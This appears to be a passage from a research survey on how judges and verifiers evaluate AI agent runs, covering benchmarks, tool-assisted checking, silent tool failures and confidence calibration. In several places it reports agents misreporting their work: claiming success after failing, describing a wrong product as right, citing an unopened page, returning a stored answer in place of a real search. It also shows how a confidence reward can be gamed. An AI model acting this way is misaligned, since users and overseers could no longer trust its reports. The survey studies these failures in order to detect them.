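- A weather study gave an average forecast error of 37.9 metres for the height of a pressure level. The code had divided by the number of latitudes, 121, when it should have used the number of longitudes, 240. This inflated the error by √(240/121), or about 1.41, and the correct figure was 26.9 metres. Comparisons between forecasting systems were unaffected, so the report looked consistent.
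- A study of error correction in quantum computers had to search for the best design. The submitted program contained a real search, but its normal setting skipped the search and returned a stored answer. To notice this, a judge has to establish which part of the code actually runs.
- A report on corporate ratings cited a web page as its main source for one company. Searching the record showed that the agent had never opened that address.

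Detecting the weather error requires a calculation, and detecting the false citation requires searching a long record. A judge with the whole record in its prompt could in principle detect the false citation, but it would have to notice that one address was missing from millions of characters. A text search can check directly whether the address appears.

Three experts labelled 50 runs for 45 kinds of failure. The agentic judge agreed with them at κ = 0.75, compared with 0.53 for Claude Opus 5 when it read only the transcript in a single call. The agentic judge found 81% of the failures the experts marked, and the transcript-only judge found 64%. The experts agreed with each other at κ = 0.85 after five rounds of refining the categories.

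This gap can't be attributed to outside evidence alone, because the transcript judge lacked the detailed rubric and the chance to revise its work as well as the files. A fairer test would give both judges the same rubric and number of attempts, and withhold only the files and tools from the transcript judge.

The procedure may also encourage the agentic judge to report too many issues. An automatic checker normally rejects an assessment with fewer than 28 issues, although it accepts fewer for some limited runs. After a rejection, the judge must add at least five more. Every issue must cite something checkable, such as a file name or a number, but a criticism can cite a real file and still be wrong. Judged against the experts' labels, 15% of the failures that the agentic judge reported were wrong, compared with 30% for the transcript judge.

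## Is the record of a run enough to judge it?

Supporters of better-trained judgment and of outside evidence disagree about how often the record of a run contains the fact that decides the verdict. Developers should work on judges that read the record better if the fact is usually there, but if it is often missing, judges need access to the files, databases and web pages that the agent left behind, which makes each verdict slower and more expensive. Agent-as-a-Verifier chose better runs than a judge that only read records, but the size of its lead depended on how the other judge produced its scores.

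### How well judges read web runs

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, tested judges on 1,302 runs in which agents used websites to shop, post messages, find information or update business records. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the runs as successes or failures. (Agent-RewardBench, by Men and colleagues, is a different test.)

Here precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepted. F1 combines the two the same way SAFE's score for long texts does.

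GPT-4o had the highest precision of the twelve judges at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed. When a second expert labelled one agent's runs on one of the five sets of tasks, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. That figure isn't directly comparable with the judges' precision, because agreement is calculated over every run and precision only over the accepted ones.

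Many of the judging errors that Lù and colleagues describe occurred even though the record contained the evidence needed to avoid them. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed success, and the judge accepted the claim. In a third run, the agent opened the wrong product but described it as the right one. The judge was given no screenshots and accepted the description, although the record contained a screenshot that showed the mistake.

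Giving a judge more of the record doesn't necessarily help. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page, 61.5% with a text outline of the page, and 62.1% with both. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this effect by always including the decisive screenshot and adding others from the same run. F1 fell as they added more. Meaningless images of the same total size did not lower it, so the drop seems to come from plausible but irrelevant screenshots competing with the decisive one. Their own judge therefore reads a short text timeline of the run and asks questions about one screenshot at a time.

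The table shows newer scores on *AgentRewardBench* beside the original ones. The official checking programs are those that came with the tasks.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official checking programs | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% | 62.6% |
| SeekJudge-9B (2026) | 74.2% | 79.2% | 76.6% |

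Newer judges have passed 70% precision, but most did so by rejecting more good runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) found the same pattern on a subset of 292 runs. General language models had a precision of 77% to 89% but a recall of only 35% to 65%. A small specialised model, Kev-4B, had the highest F1, at 75.0%, with a precision of 65.3%. Small differences mean little because the subset differs from the full test. Still, overall performance has improved much less than precision alone suggests.

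These scores mainly measure how well a judge reads the record of a run. The experts who labelled the runs worked from screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning, and checked the website only when the screenshots weren't enough. If a run changed something that never appeared on screen, the label may be wrong too.

Wan and colleagues also provide evidence that a judge that reads only the record can be good enough for training. They trained some agents with rewards from their judge and others with rewards from the official programs, which inspect the final state. Across two models and three kinds of computer task, the agents trained with the judge succeeded on an average of 29.8% of test tasks, compared with 26.5% for the others. The difference is about 2.9 times its standard error. Part of the advantage may come from the judge's finer scores, since the programs give only a yes or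 no. But in the one setting where the researchers also reduced the judge's reward to yes or no, the agents trained with it still did better, at 35.9% to 30.4%. Evidently, a program with access to the final state doesn't always give a better reward if it checks that state too rigidly.

### The same judge with and without tools

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested the value of outside evidence more directly by having the same models judge the same runs with and without tools. Their benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs of three types:

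- Search tasks, where commercial research systems answered questions with several acceptable answers or with long lists of items.
- Data tasks, where agents changed folders of files or a PostgreSQL database. These come from MCPMark.
- Office tasks, where agents edited PowerPoint, Word and Excel files.

For the data and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions in a separate copy of the environment to recreate the state the agent had left. A judge with tools could then open the files or query the database. For the search tasks, the judge could browse the web. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three repetitions.

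| Task | Runs | GPT-5-mini without tools | GPT-5-mini with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2 without tools | DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools | Gemini 3 Pro without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad search | 27 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
| Deep search | 156 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 | 75.7 |
| PostgreSQL | 100 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
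| PowerPoint | 42 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| Word | 24 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Excel | 38 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 74.3 |
| Average | 516 | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 75.1 |

Tools raised both models' scores on every kind of task, by about 13 points on average. GPT-5-mini gained between 17.5 and 31.2 points on the office tasks but only 1.8 on PostgreSQL, which is within the variation between repetitions. One likely reason is that a database command shows what it changes, while a click at certain coordinates reveals little about the resulting slide. The researchers supplied the office runs as raw actions, so a fuller record might have narrowed the gap. The Universal Verifier, for example, accepts few failed runs when it has a full set of screenshots.

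The average gives each row equal weight, although the three office categories contain only a fifth of the runs. Weighting the rows by number of runs would lower GPT-5-mini's gain from 13.4 points to about 9.5 and raise DeepSeek's from 12.9 to about 13.7.

Shi and colleagues conclude that their tool-using judges consistently outperform the best judges without tools, but their results only partly support this. DeepSeek with tools averaged 2.3 points more than Gemini 3 Pro without them. But Gemini's average of 75.1 was higher than the 72.4 of GPT-5-mini with tools at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini had the best score in the table on three of the seven kinds of task. At the medium setting, GPT-5-mini with tools averaged 76.0. A stronger judge can therefore make up for much of the evidence that tools would provide on these tasks, though nobody tested how much Gemini 3 Pro would improve with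 tools.

Some of the low scores are also below what a judge would get by accepting every run. The published error rates imply that half the office runs succeeded, so such a judge would have an F1 of 66.7. GPT-5-mini without tools scored lower than this on all three office applications because it rejected too many good runs. On PowerPoint, it rejected 67% of successful runs without tools and 29% with them, while it accepted about 15% of failed runs in both cases. Being able to open the presentation mainly helped it recognise good work.

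### Why access is not enough

With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 could read every file the agent had left, yet it accepted 49% of the failed file runs, about the same as without tools. On PostgreSQL, it accepted 57% of the failed runs with tools and 70% without. Its F1 on these tasks was higher with tools partly because it accepted more of the successful runs.

Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's errors on the file tasks by cause. In only about 5% had it left out a necessary tool call. In 56% it misread what a tool returned, and in 37% it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In one task, the agent was told to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder, and it left one copy of each file behind. The judge saw this when it compared the files, but called the agent's reading of the task "defensible" and passed the run. The official script required every copy to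 be moved. A user might have agreed with the judge, which raises the separate problem of how far to trust benchmark labels.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce such errors. GPT-5-mini with tools averaged 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without extended reasoning and 77.1 with it. But allowing DeepSeek more rounds of interaction helped on every kind of task where the researchers tried it, most of all when the limit had been very low. A judge that can make only a few tool calls may never open the relevant file.

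The way developers connect a judge to its tools also matters. GPT-5-mini scored 51.1 on broad search when it used ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. That was almost ten points lower than its score with no tools. In a smaller test of four other models on three kinds of task, tools improved 11 of 12 scores. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on the file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

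### Why other benchmarks show no such gain

You et al. compared five agentic judges with three models that reason about the supplied text but gather no evidence. They used published scores where these existed and ran the remaining tests themselves. TIR-Judge, which can run code while it reasons, was the strongest agentic judge overall. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | TIR-Judge | Four other agentic judges | Three reasoning models |
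|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1 | 52.0–87.6 | 80.1–86.0 |
| RM-Bench | 83.7 | 50.2–66.9 | 70.4–73.9 |
| JudgeBench | 66.7 | 44.8–51.9 | 64.6–67.7 |

Agentic judges did not consistently outperform reasoning models. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge scored well above the reasoning models, but the other four agentic judges scored below all of them. On JudgeBench, two of the three reasoning models narrowly beat TIR-Judge, and the other agentic judges scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

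This is compatible with the results of *AJ-Bench* because the benchmarks test different things. In RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the judge picks the better of two fixed responses. It can usually find the deciding fact in the text or infer it from the text, so there is little to look up with a tool. Running code can still help with the inference. On RM-Bench's mathematics questions, TIR-Judge scored 91.9%, compared with 83.9% for the best reasoning model. *AJ-Bench*, by contrast, uses tasks chosen to make judges look beyond the record.

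A simple formula shows how the mix of cases affects the average. Let h be the share of cases in which the deciding fact is outside the supplied text. Then

average gain from tools = h × (gain on those cases) + (1 − h) × (gain on the rest).

Suppose tools raise a judge's accuracy by 30 percentage points when the fact is missing but lower it by 5 points otherwise, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If h is the share of cases where the fact is missing, tools improve average accuracy only when h is greater than 5/35, or about 14%. With these invented figures, the same judge would lose 5 points on a benchmark where h is 0 and gain 12.5 on one where h is 0.5.

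The survey's comparison also has a weakness that *AJ-Bench* avoids. The survey's judges differ in their underlying models and training as well as in their use of tools, and some of its agentic judges gather no outside evidence. Multi-Agent Verification, for instance, only combines the opinions of several verifiers.

### Reading first and inspecting when necessary

If outside evidence matters only in some cases, a judge could save effort by reading the record first. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a verifier called VAGEN on this principle. It starts with the task, the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, so that the verifier isn't swayed by what the agent intended to do. VAGEN then works in up to three stages:

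1. If the final screenshot and the summary clearly show success or failure, it gives its verdict.
2. If they don't, it opens earlier screenshots from the run.
3. If the record still doesn't settle the matter, it inspects the computer itself by running commands or using the applications.

For the Lisbon booking, a final page reading "request accepted" would leave the outcome unclear. An earlier screenshot might show the new date and price, but not whether the hotel made the change, so VAGEN would open the reservation page to check.

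Cui and colleagues tested it on 361 desktop tasks, with one strong agent and one weak one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was always the judge, so in the first column of results it was judging its own runs. The table shows the judge's agreement with labels that people had corrected.

| Verifier | Evidence it uses | Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs | UI-TARS-1.5-7B's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullTrajEval | All actions and the last 15 screenshots | 84.7% | 85.3% |
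| ProRe | Mainly inspection of the computer | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | The record, then inspection if needed | 92.9% | 93.4% |

FullTrajEval did not see the whole record, since runs could last 50 steps. A further experiment separates the effect of seeing more screenshots from the effect of inspecting the computer, although it used the official scripts' labels, which reject some valid solutions. VAGEN agreed with those labels on 83.1% of Claude's runs. Its agreement fell to 78.5% without the tools for inspecting the computer, about the same as FullTrajEval's 78.1%, and to 80.5% when it could inspect the computer but couldn't open earlier screenshots. Each kind of evidence therefore improved agreement even when VAGEN already had the other.

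VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps per verdict, compared with 25.2 for ProRe and 6.4 for the version that only read the record. Whether a few points of accuracy justify the extra steps depends on the use. Cui and colleagues calculate what happens when a verifier selects one of many attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds with probability p, and the verifier is right with probability a on successes and failures alike, then with enough independent attempts the chance that the selected run is a success approaches

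p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)).

For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, a verifier with FullTrajEval's accuracy on the weaker agent's runs (85.3%) would choose a successful attempt about 71% of the time, and one with VAGEN's accuracy (93.4%) would do so about 86% of the time. Both estimates assume that the verifier's errors on different attempts are unrelated, which is optimistic when the attempts share a misleading feature.

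The weak point of VAGEN's three stages is the decision to stop. If the hotel's page shows "booking confirmed" but the hotel later drops the change, the record looks clear and VAGEN may never reach the third stage. The method saves effort when the record is visibly incomplete or visibly sufficient, but it doesn't protect against a record that looks complete but is wrong.

### When a faithful record misleads

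Tools can produce such records without obviously malfunctioning. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) studied ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific databases and programs for AI agents. They call a failure silent if the tool call appears to succeed, but the result is incomplete or otherwise inadequate for the task and nothing alerts the agent or the user.

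The researchers manually checked 198 test cases on 15 tools and confirmed 91 silent failures. Of these, 52 arose in the tools' APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data, and 25 in the wrappers, the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. The researchers wrote the cases to test problems they already suspected, so the proportion isn't an estimate of how often tools fail in general.

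In one case, a search of EMDB, a molecular structure database with more than 61,000 entries, could return at most 1,000 results. An agent asked for every matching entry might receive the first 1,000 and report them as the full set. In another, the wrapper for ClinicalTrials.gov returned a success status and an empty list of outcomes for a trial, while the website showed that no results had been posted. The record of either run would contain exactly what the tool returned, and a judge reading it would see a successful call followed by a reasonable answer.

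Sometimes the record contains the right data but omits what they mean. ChIP-Atlas, a database about how proteins bind to DNA, reports scores calculated as

score = −10 × log₁₀(q),

where q is a measure of statistical significance and smaller values are stronger evidence. A score of 500 therefore means q = 10⁻⁵⁰. The agent treated 500 as a raw count. To catch this, a judge would need to know the formula or look it up in the documentation.

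Silent failures strengthen the case for outside evidence, but they also limit what an agentic judge can check with the agent's own tools. A judge that repeats the EMDB search through the same wrapper gets the same 1,000 entries and may take the match as confirmation. Singh and colleagues found the failures by comparing the agent's results with the original API, the website and the documentation. A judge would also need access to the data that doesn't depend on the agent's tools.

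### A comparison that would settle the question

The cleanest experiment would give one judge model the same runs, instructions and computing budget under three conditions: the full record alone, the final state alone, and both. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) uses similar conditions to study how well judges detect harm done by agents. Its software blocks evidence the judge isn't supposed to have, so the experiment doesn't rely on telling the judge to ignore it.

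In *APEX-Agents* (2026), the judge sees the agent's output and a log of the changes it made, but not the steps it took. The judge checks one criterion at a time and was right on 98.5% of the criteria that experts had labelled. Tasks have about four criteria each, so if the judge's errors were independent, it would get every criterion right on about 94% of runs. This suggests that a record of the steps adds little when good criteria describe the finished work. It would matter more for requirements about conduct, such as asking the user before making a payment.

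The choice of runs would matter as much as the conditions. Some runs should come in pairs with identical records but different final states, such as one Lisbon booking that the hotel changed and one that it dropped. Other pairs should differ in something the record shows, such as the cereal left in the cart, to measure how well the judge reads the record. A third group should contain silent tool failures, and some judges should use the agent's tools while others use an independent source. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) compares versions of its agentic judge with McNemar's test, which considers only the runs where one judge is right and the other wrong. The same test would suit this experiment because every judge would see the same runs.

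Researchers would then need to estimate h, the share of cases where the record lacks the deciding fact, from the runs of agents in ordinary use. They can't estimate it from benchmarks, because benchmark designers choose which tasks to include. A developer whose agents mostly write to databases through well-tested tools may find that h is close to zero, while one whose agents book hotels through unfamiliar websites may find that it is large enough to justify inspecting every run.

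## Can a model recognise errors in its own work?

An agent is usually the easiest judge to use for its own run, because it already has the request, the record and the tools. But an agent that picked the wrong reservation because it misread the guest's name may misread the name again when it checks. Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged smaller models' answers more accurately than their own, although they tested only short answers without tools.

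### Confidence after searching and after running code

In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (January 2026), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues examined how tools affect a model's confidence in its answers. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three conditions: answering from memory, using a tool because the prompt told it to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning had taught it how. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics.

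Their measure is

mean confidence on wrong answers = (sum of the stated confidence on wrong answers) / (number of wrong answers).

A value of 0.9 means the model was on average 90% sure of its wrong answers. The researchers used only questions that all three versions got wrong, so the scores cover the same questions.

| Questions | Tool | From memory | Tool, prompted | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
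| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A search engine returns noisy evidence, even when the pages don't answer the question. The model may take the presence of results, or words that match its query, as support for its answer. An interpreter gives deterministic feedback, and a faulty program often stops with an error message, although it can also run without errors and give the wrong answer.

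The two agents differed in the direction of change, but neither ended up well calibrated. After training, the code agent was still 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers, about as confident as the model had been when it answered factual questions from memory. The measure ignores right answers, so a model could improve its score by lowering its confidence in everything. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the trained code agent's confidence had an AUC of 0.489, no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The search agent answered only factual questions and the code agent only mathematical ones, so the subject may explain part of the difference.

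The hotel's reservation system falls between the two kinds of tool. It would reject an impossible date, as an interpreter would, but it returns "request accepted" even if the agent has chosen the wrong reservation.

### Tests on larger models

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested much larger models on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent finished a task, they asked a reviewer built on the same model how likely the agent's changes were to be correct. The results show that large models are overconfident too. The reviewer could read the code but not run it, so the study doesn't test the difference between search and code execution.

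| Model | Tasks solved | Reviewer's average estimate | Reviewer's AUC | AUC of an estimate made before the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The last column comes from agents that saw only the task and the existing code. They ranked the tasks slightly better than the reviewers who had seen the finished work. Each of the three differences is small enough to be chance, but all of them favour the agents that had not seen the work. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

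Claude also estimated the chance of success while the agents were working. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The drop was slightly larger in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points), so seeing more of a run made the model less confident without making its confidence more informative.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. In one task, an agent had added a missing field to a search request. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would drop the field and gave it 25%, and the change did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new prompt lowered confidence about equally on good and bad work. Statistically rescaling the original estimates would have calibrated them better, with an average error of 0.01 instead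 of 0.30, but this requires a set of runs with known outcomes. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad work, and the AUC rose to 0.57 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three prompting methods it compared. The confidence scores were still useful for ranking, so an agent's confidence may help a person decide which runs to check first, even when the percentages are wrong.

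### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer and ignores how sure the model was. Xuan and colleagues therefore had their search agents state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and made the reward depend on both. An earlier method subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

reward = c − λ × (q − c)²,

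where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the weight of the confidence term. With λ = 1, a right answer with confidence 0 earns 1 − 1 = 0. A wrong answer with confidence 0 also earns 0. The agent can therefore avoid any penalty by giving a careless answer and stating no confidence in it.

The incentive to find the right answer is also weak on hard questions. If the agent has a probability p of being right and states exactly that confidence, its average reward is

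p × [1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p) × p² = p².

Raising the model's chance of success from 5% to 10% increases its average reward by only 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under a plain reward of 1 for each right answer.

Xuan and colleagues propose a margin-separated reward:

right answer: 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − q)²]

wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

The positive numbers β₁ and β₂ set the weight of the confidence terms. A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever the agent's confidence. The table uses β₁ = β₂ = 1 as an example.

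| Stated confidence | Brier, λ = 1: right | Brier, λ = 1: wrong | Margin-separated: right | Margin-separated: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

A smaller λ also creates a gap. With λ = 1/3, a right answer earns at least 2/3. The margin-separated reward in the table is exactly twice the Brier reward with λ = 1/2. The two methods differ in substance only when β₁ and β₂ are unequal, and then the agent earns most by misstating its confidence. For example, if β₂ is twice β₁, an agent with an even chance of being right earns most by stating a confidence of one third.

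The next table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter search agent. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. SimpleQA-verified is a set of factual questions that the researchers didn't use in training.

| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
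| Brier, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

With λ = 1, the agent had excellent calibration but answered only about half as many of the Natural Questions correctly, as one would expect if it gave up on hard questions and reported low confidence. The margin-separated reward preserved accuracy and cut calibration error by 43% on Natural Questions and 68% on SimpleQA-verified, but it was only slightly better than the Brier reward with λ = 1/3.

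The same reward also reduced the code agent's calibration error, but more error remained on harder problems. Calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and from 0.692 to 0.573 on the harder AIME 2024. Xuan and colleagues trained models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on questions with short answers. They say it is unclear how the effect changes with scale, and they leave long reports to future work.

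### Noticing and repairing a failed call

A confidence score doesn't identify what an agent needs to fix. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find and repair specific errors in a sequence of tool calls. It distinguished four kinds of model error: choosing an unsuitable tool, inventing a tool, using the wrong argument names and giving wrong argument values. A fifth kind comes from outside the model, such as a connection timeout.

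The basic test has 1,490 examples, each stopping partway through a task. If the last call contains a mistake, the model should say so, name the kind of mistake and make a corrected call. Some examples contain no mistake, so a model can't do well by always reporting one. After an outside failure, the model should retry a limited number of times, then skip the step or ask the user for guidance.

GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 69.0%. It correctly judged whether there was a mistake in 78.7% of cases and chose the right tool for the corrected call in 86.1%. But it correctly retried a call after an outside failure, the simplest repair, in only 21.0% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B managed 63.1%. ToolACE-8B, which its developers trained specifically for tool calls, scored only 13.0% at detecting mistakes, so that training evidently didn't teach it to check its calls.

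These models are old, and the test may also make self-checking look easier than it is. GPT-4o generated many of the planted mistakes by imitating common errors, so the tested models were often checking errors they hadn't made. When Huang and colleagues looked at models' errors on four existing benchmarks, GPT-4o recovered from 17% to 54% of them. Many planted mistakes also produce an error message, while the wrong reservation in Lisbon would produce a normal confirmation.

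### Predicting the result before acting

An agent can't safely try a booking five times and keep the best result. Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025), in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, therefore trained a model to predict what would happen after a tool call before making it. Their method, DyMo (short for dynamics modelling), works in two stages:

1. In training, the model learns from logs that contain a request, a call and the system's response. It learns both to write calls and to predict the responses.
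2. In use, the model drafts several calls, predicts the response to each, and makes only the call with the highest predicted probability of success.

In the experiments, the "response" was the message from the checker in BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark. The model therefore learned to predict whether the checker would accept a call, much like the reward models for tool calls, except that one model both wrote and judged the calls. After the first round of training, its predictions were right 93.6% of the time, while its own calls succeeded 72.8% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right about 73% of the time, but the gap between that and 93.6% means that the model could recognise many bad calls that it would otherwise have made.

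After further training, choosing among 64 drafts of a call instead of using the first one raised the model's success rate from 84.3% to 88.4%. Guo and colleagues also let the model refuse a request when no draft had a predicted chance of success above 92%. With one draft, it refused 23.8% of requests, and about 94.5% of the calls it made were correct. Based on its 84.3% success rate without refusals, about half of the refused calls would have been correct. With 64 drafts, it refused only 13.3% of requests at similar precision.

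Guo and colleagues report a true-negative rate below 50% and describe it as a tendency to reject correct calls. By the usual definition, that rate would mean the model accepted more than half of its failed calls. On either reading, the model's judgments of its own calls became less balanced as failures grew rarer in training. The tests covered only single-turn requests. A model could learn from logs that a hotel often rejects late changes, but it could not establish by prediction alone whether the hotel dropped a particular request.

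### Reading success from internal activations

A model may also contain information about its errors that it doesn't express. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla looked for this information in models' internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. They tested three coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on tasks in Bash (a command language for operating computers), SQL (a database language) and Python.

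Their first method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how far the internal state moves between steps. If h₁ and h₂ are the lists of activations at two neighbouring points, one of its distances is

d = 1 − (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ × ‖h₂‖),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. A simple statistical model predicts success from 28 such features. The second method, the Action Representation Probe, averages the activations at the end of each action, compresses them to 64 numbers and predicts success from those. Both need runs with known outcomes for training.

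The table shows the published AUCs averaged across the three models. The first two methods use only the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote. The first combines them into one score, and the second tracks how they change during the run.

| Method | Bash | SQL | Python | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, one score | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Token probabilities, changes over the run | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
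| Latent Trajectory Dynamics | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Action Representation Probe | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Mammen and colleagues emphasise that one of their two methods had the highest AUC in all nine combinations of model and task type. On average, however, movement of the internal state was no more informative than changes in token probabilities, and only the probe of actions did clearly better.

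The probe may be learning which tasks are hard rather than detecting errors, because activations also reflect what the task is about. Such a probe would still help a developer decide which runs to inspect, but it wouldn't show that the model had recognised a mistake. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Judging claims in long text

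A model can also check its own long text one claim at a time. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this approach, split model-written biographies into atomic claims and asked the model that wrote each biography whether each claim was correct. The Self-Known score is the percentage of supported claims that the model judged correct, and the Self-Unknown score is the percentage of unsupported claims it judged incorrect.

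When Tu and colleagues added "None of the above" to the options "True" and "False", ChatGPT approved many fewer supported claims but almost as many unsupported ones as before. They interpret this as a sign that the model had been unsure, but the new option hardly helped it catch errors.

They also derived a formula for F, the share of claims that are true:

F = (1 − Self-Unknown) / (2 − Self-Unknown − Self-Known)

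With a Self-Known score of 0.9 and a Self-Unknown score of 0.5, F is 0.83. If Self-Unknown rises to 0.8, F falls to 0.67, even though the model has become better at spotting its false claims. This happens because the derivation assumes that the model calls exactly as many claims true as are true. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence would break this assumption, and overconfidence is the main problem in the studies of agents.

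Giving the models passages from Wikipedia reduced the number of unsupported claims, although these claims still became more common later in the text. The passages also made Gemini 1.5 Pro worse at recognising its own true claims, probably because many of them came from the passages and not from its memory. The model that wrote the bus report would have the same difficulty if it judged a battery price without reopening the price list.

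In more recent methods, the model states its confidence as it writes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. During training, a fact-checking model compared the sentences with evidence, and the reward penalised confident errors most heavily. The table shows how well three methods scored sentences in biographies, using the 8-billion-parameter model. A rank correlation of 1 means that sentences with higher confidence are always more accurate.

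| Method | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.286 | 0.173 |
| LUQ, which compares several sampled answers | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| LoVeC | 0.042 | 0.647 |

LoVeC gave far more realistic percentages than LUQ but ranked the sentences only slightly better. It also ran about 20 times faster because it needs one answer instead of several. Agreement between samples can also be misleading. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that independent answers to trivia questions often repeat the same error.

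In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a probe that reads the model's activations. It gives each token a probability of belonging to an invented name, date or citation. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUC of 0.87, or 0.90 when they also adjusted the model slightly. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across sampled answers, had an AUC of 0.71.

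A model with web search provided the labels for these tests. It found 80.6% of deliberately inserted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged items. Probes trained on one model also worked on text from others. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes detect general patterns of invention, which suggests that a model may not need special access to its own knowledge to spot these errors.

A probe of this kind could flag an invented bus manufacturer in the council's report, but it wouldn't detect a missing section on the grid connection or a battery life that changes between chapters. Calibrating confidence for a whole report is harder still. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) describes a research agent that estimates confidence while it prepares a report, but notes that direct calibration is largely infeasible because open-ended reports have no definitive reference answers.

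### Whether another model does better

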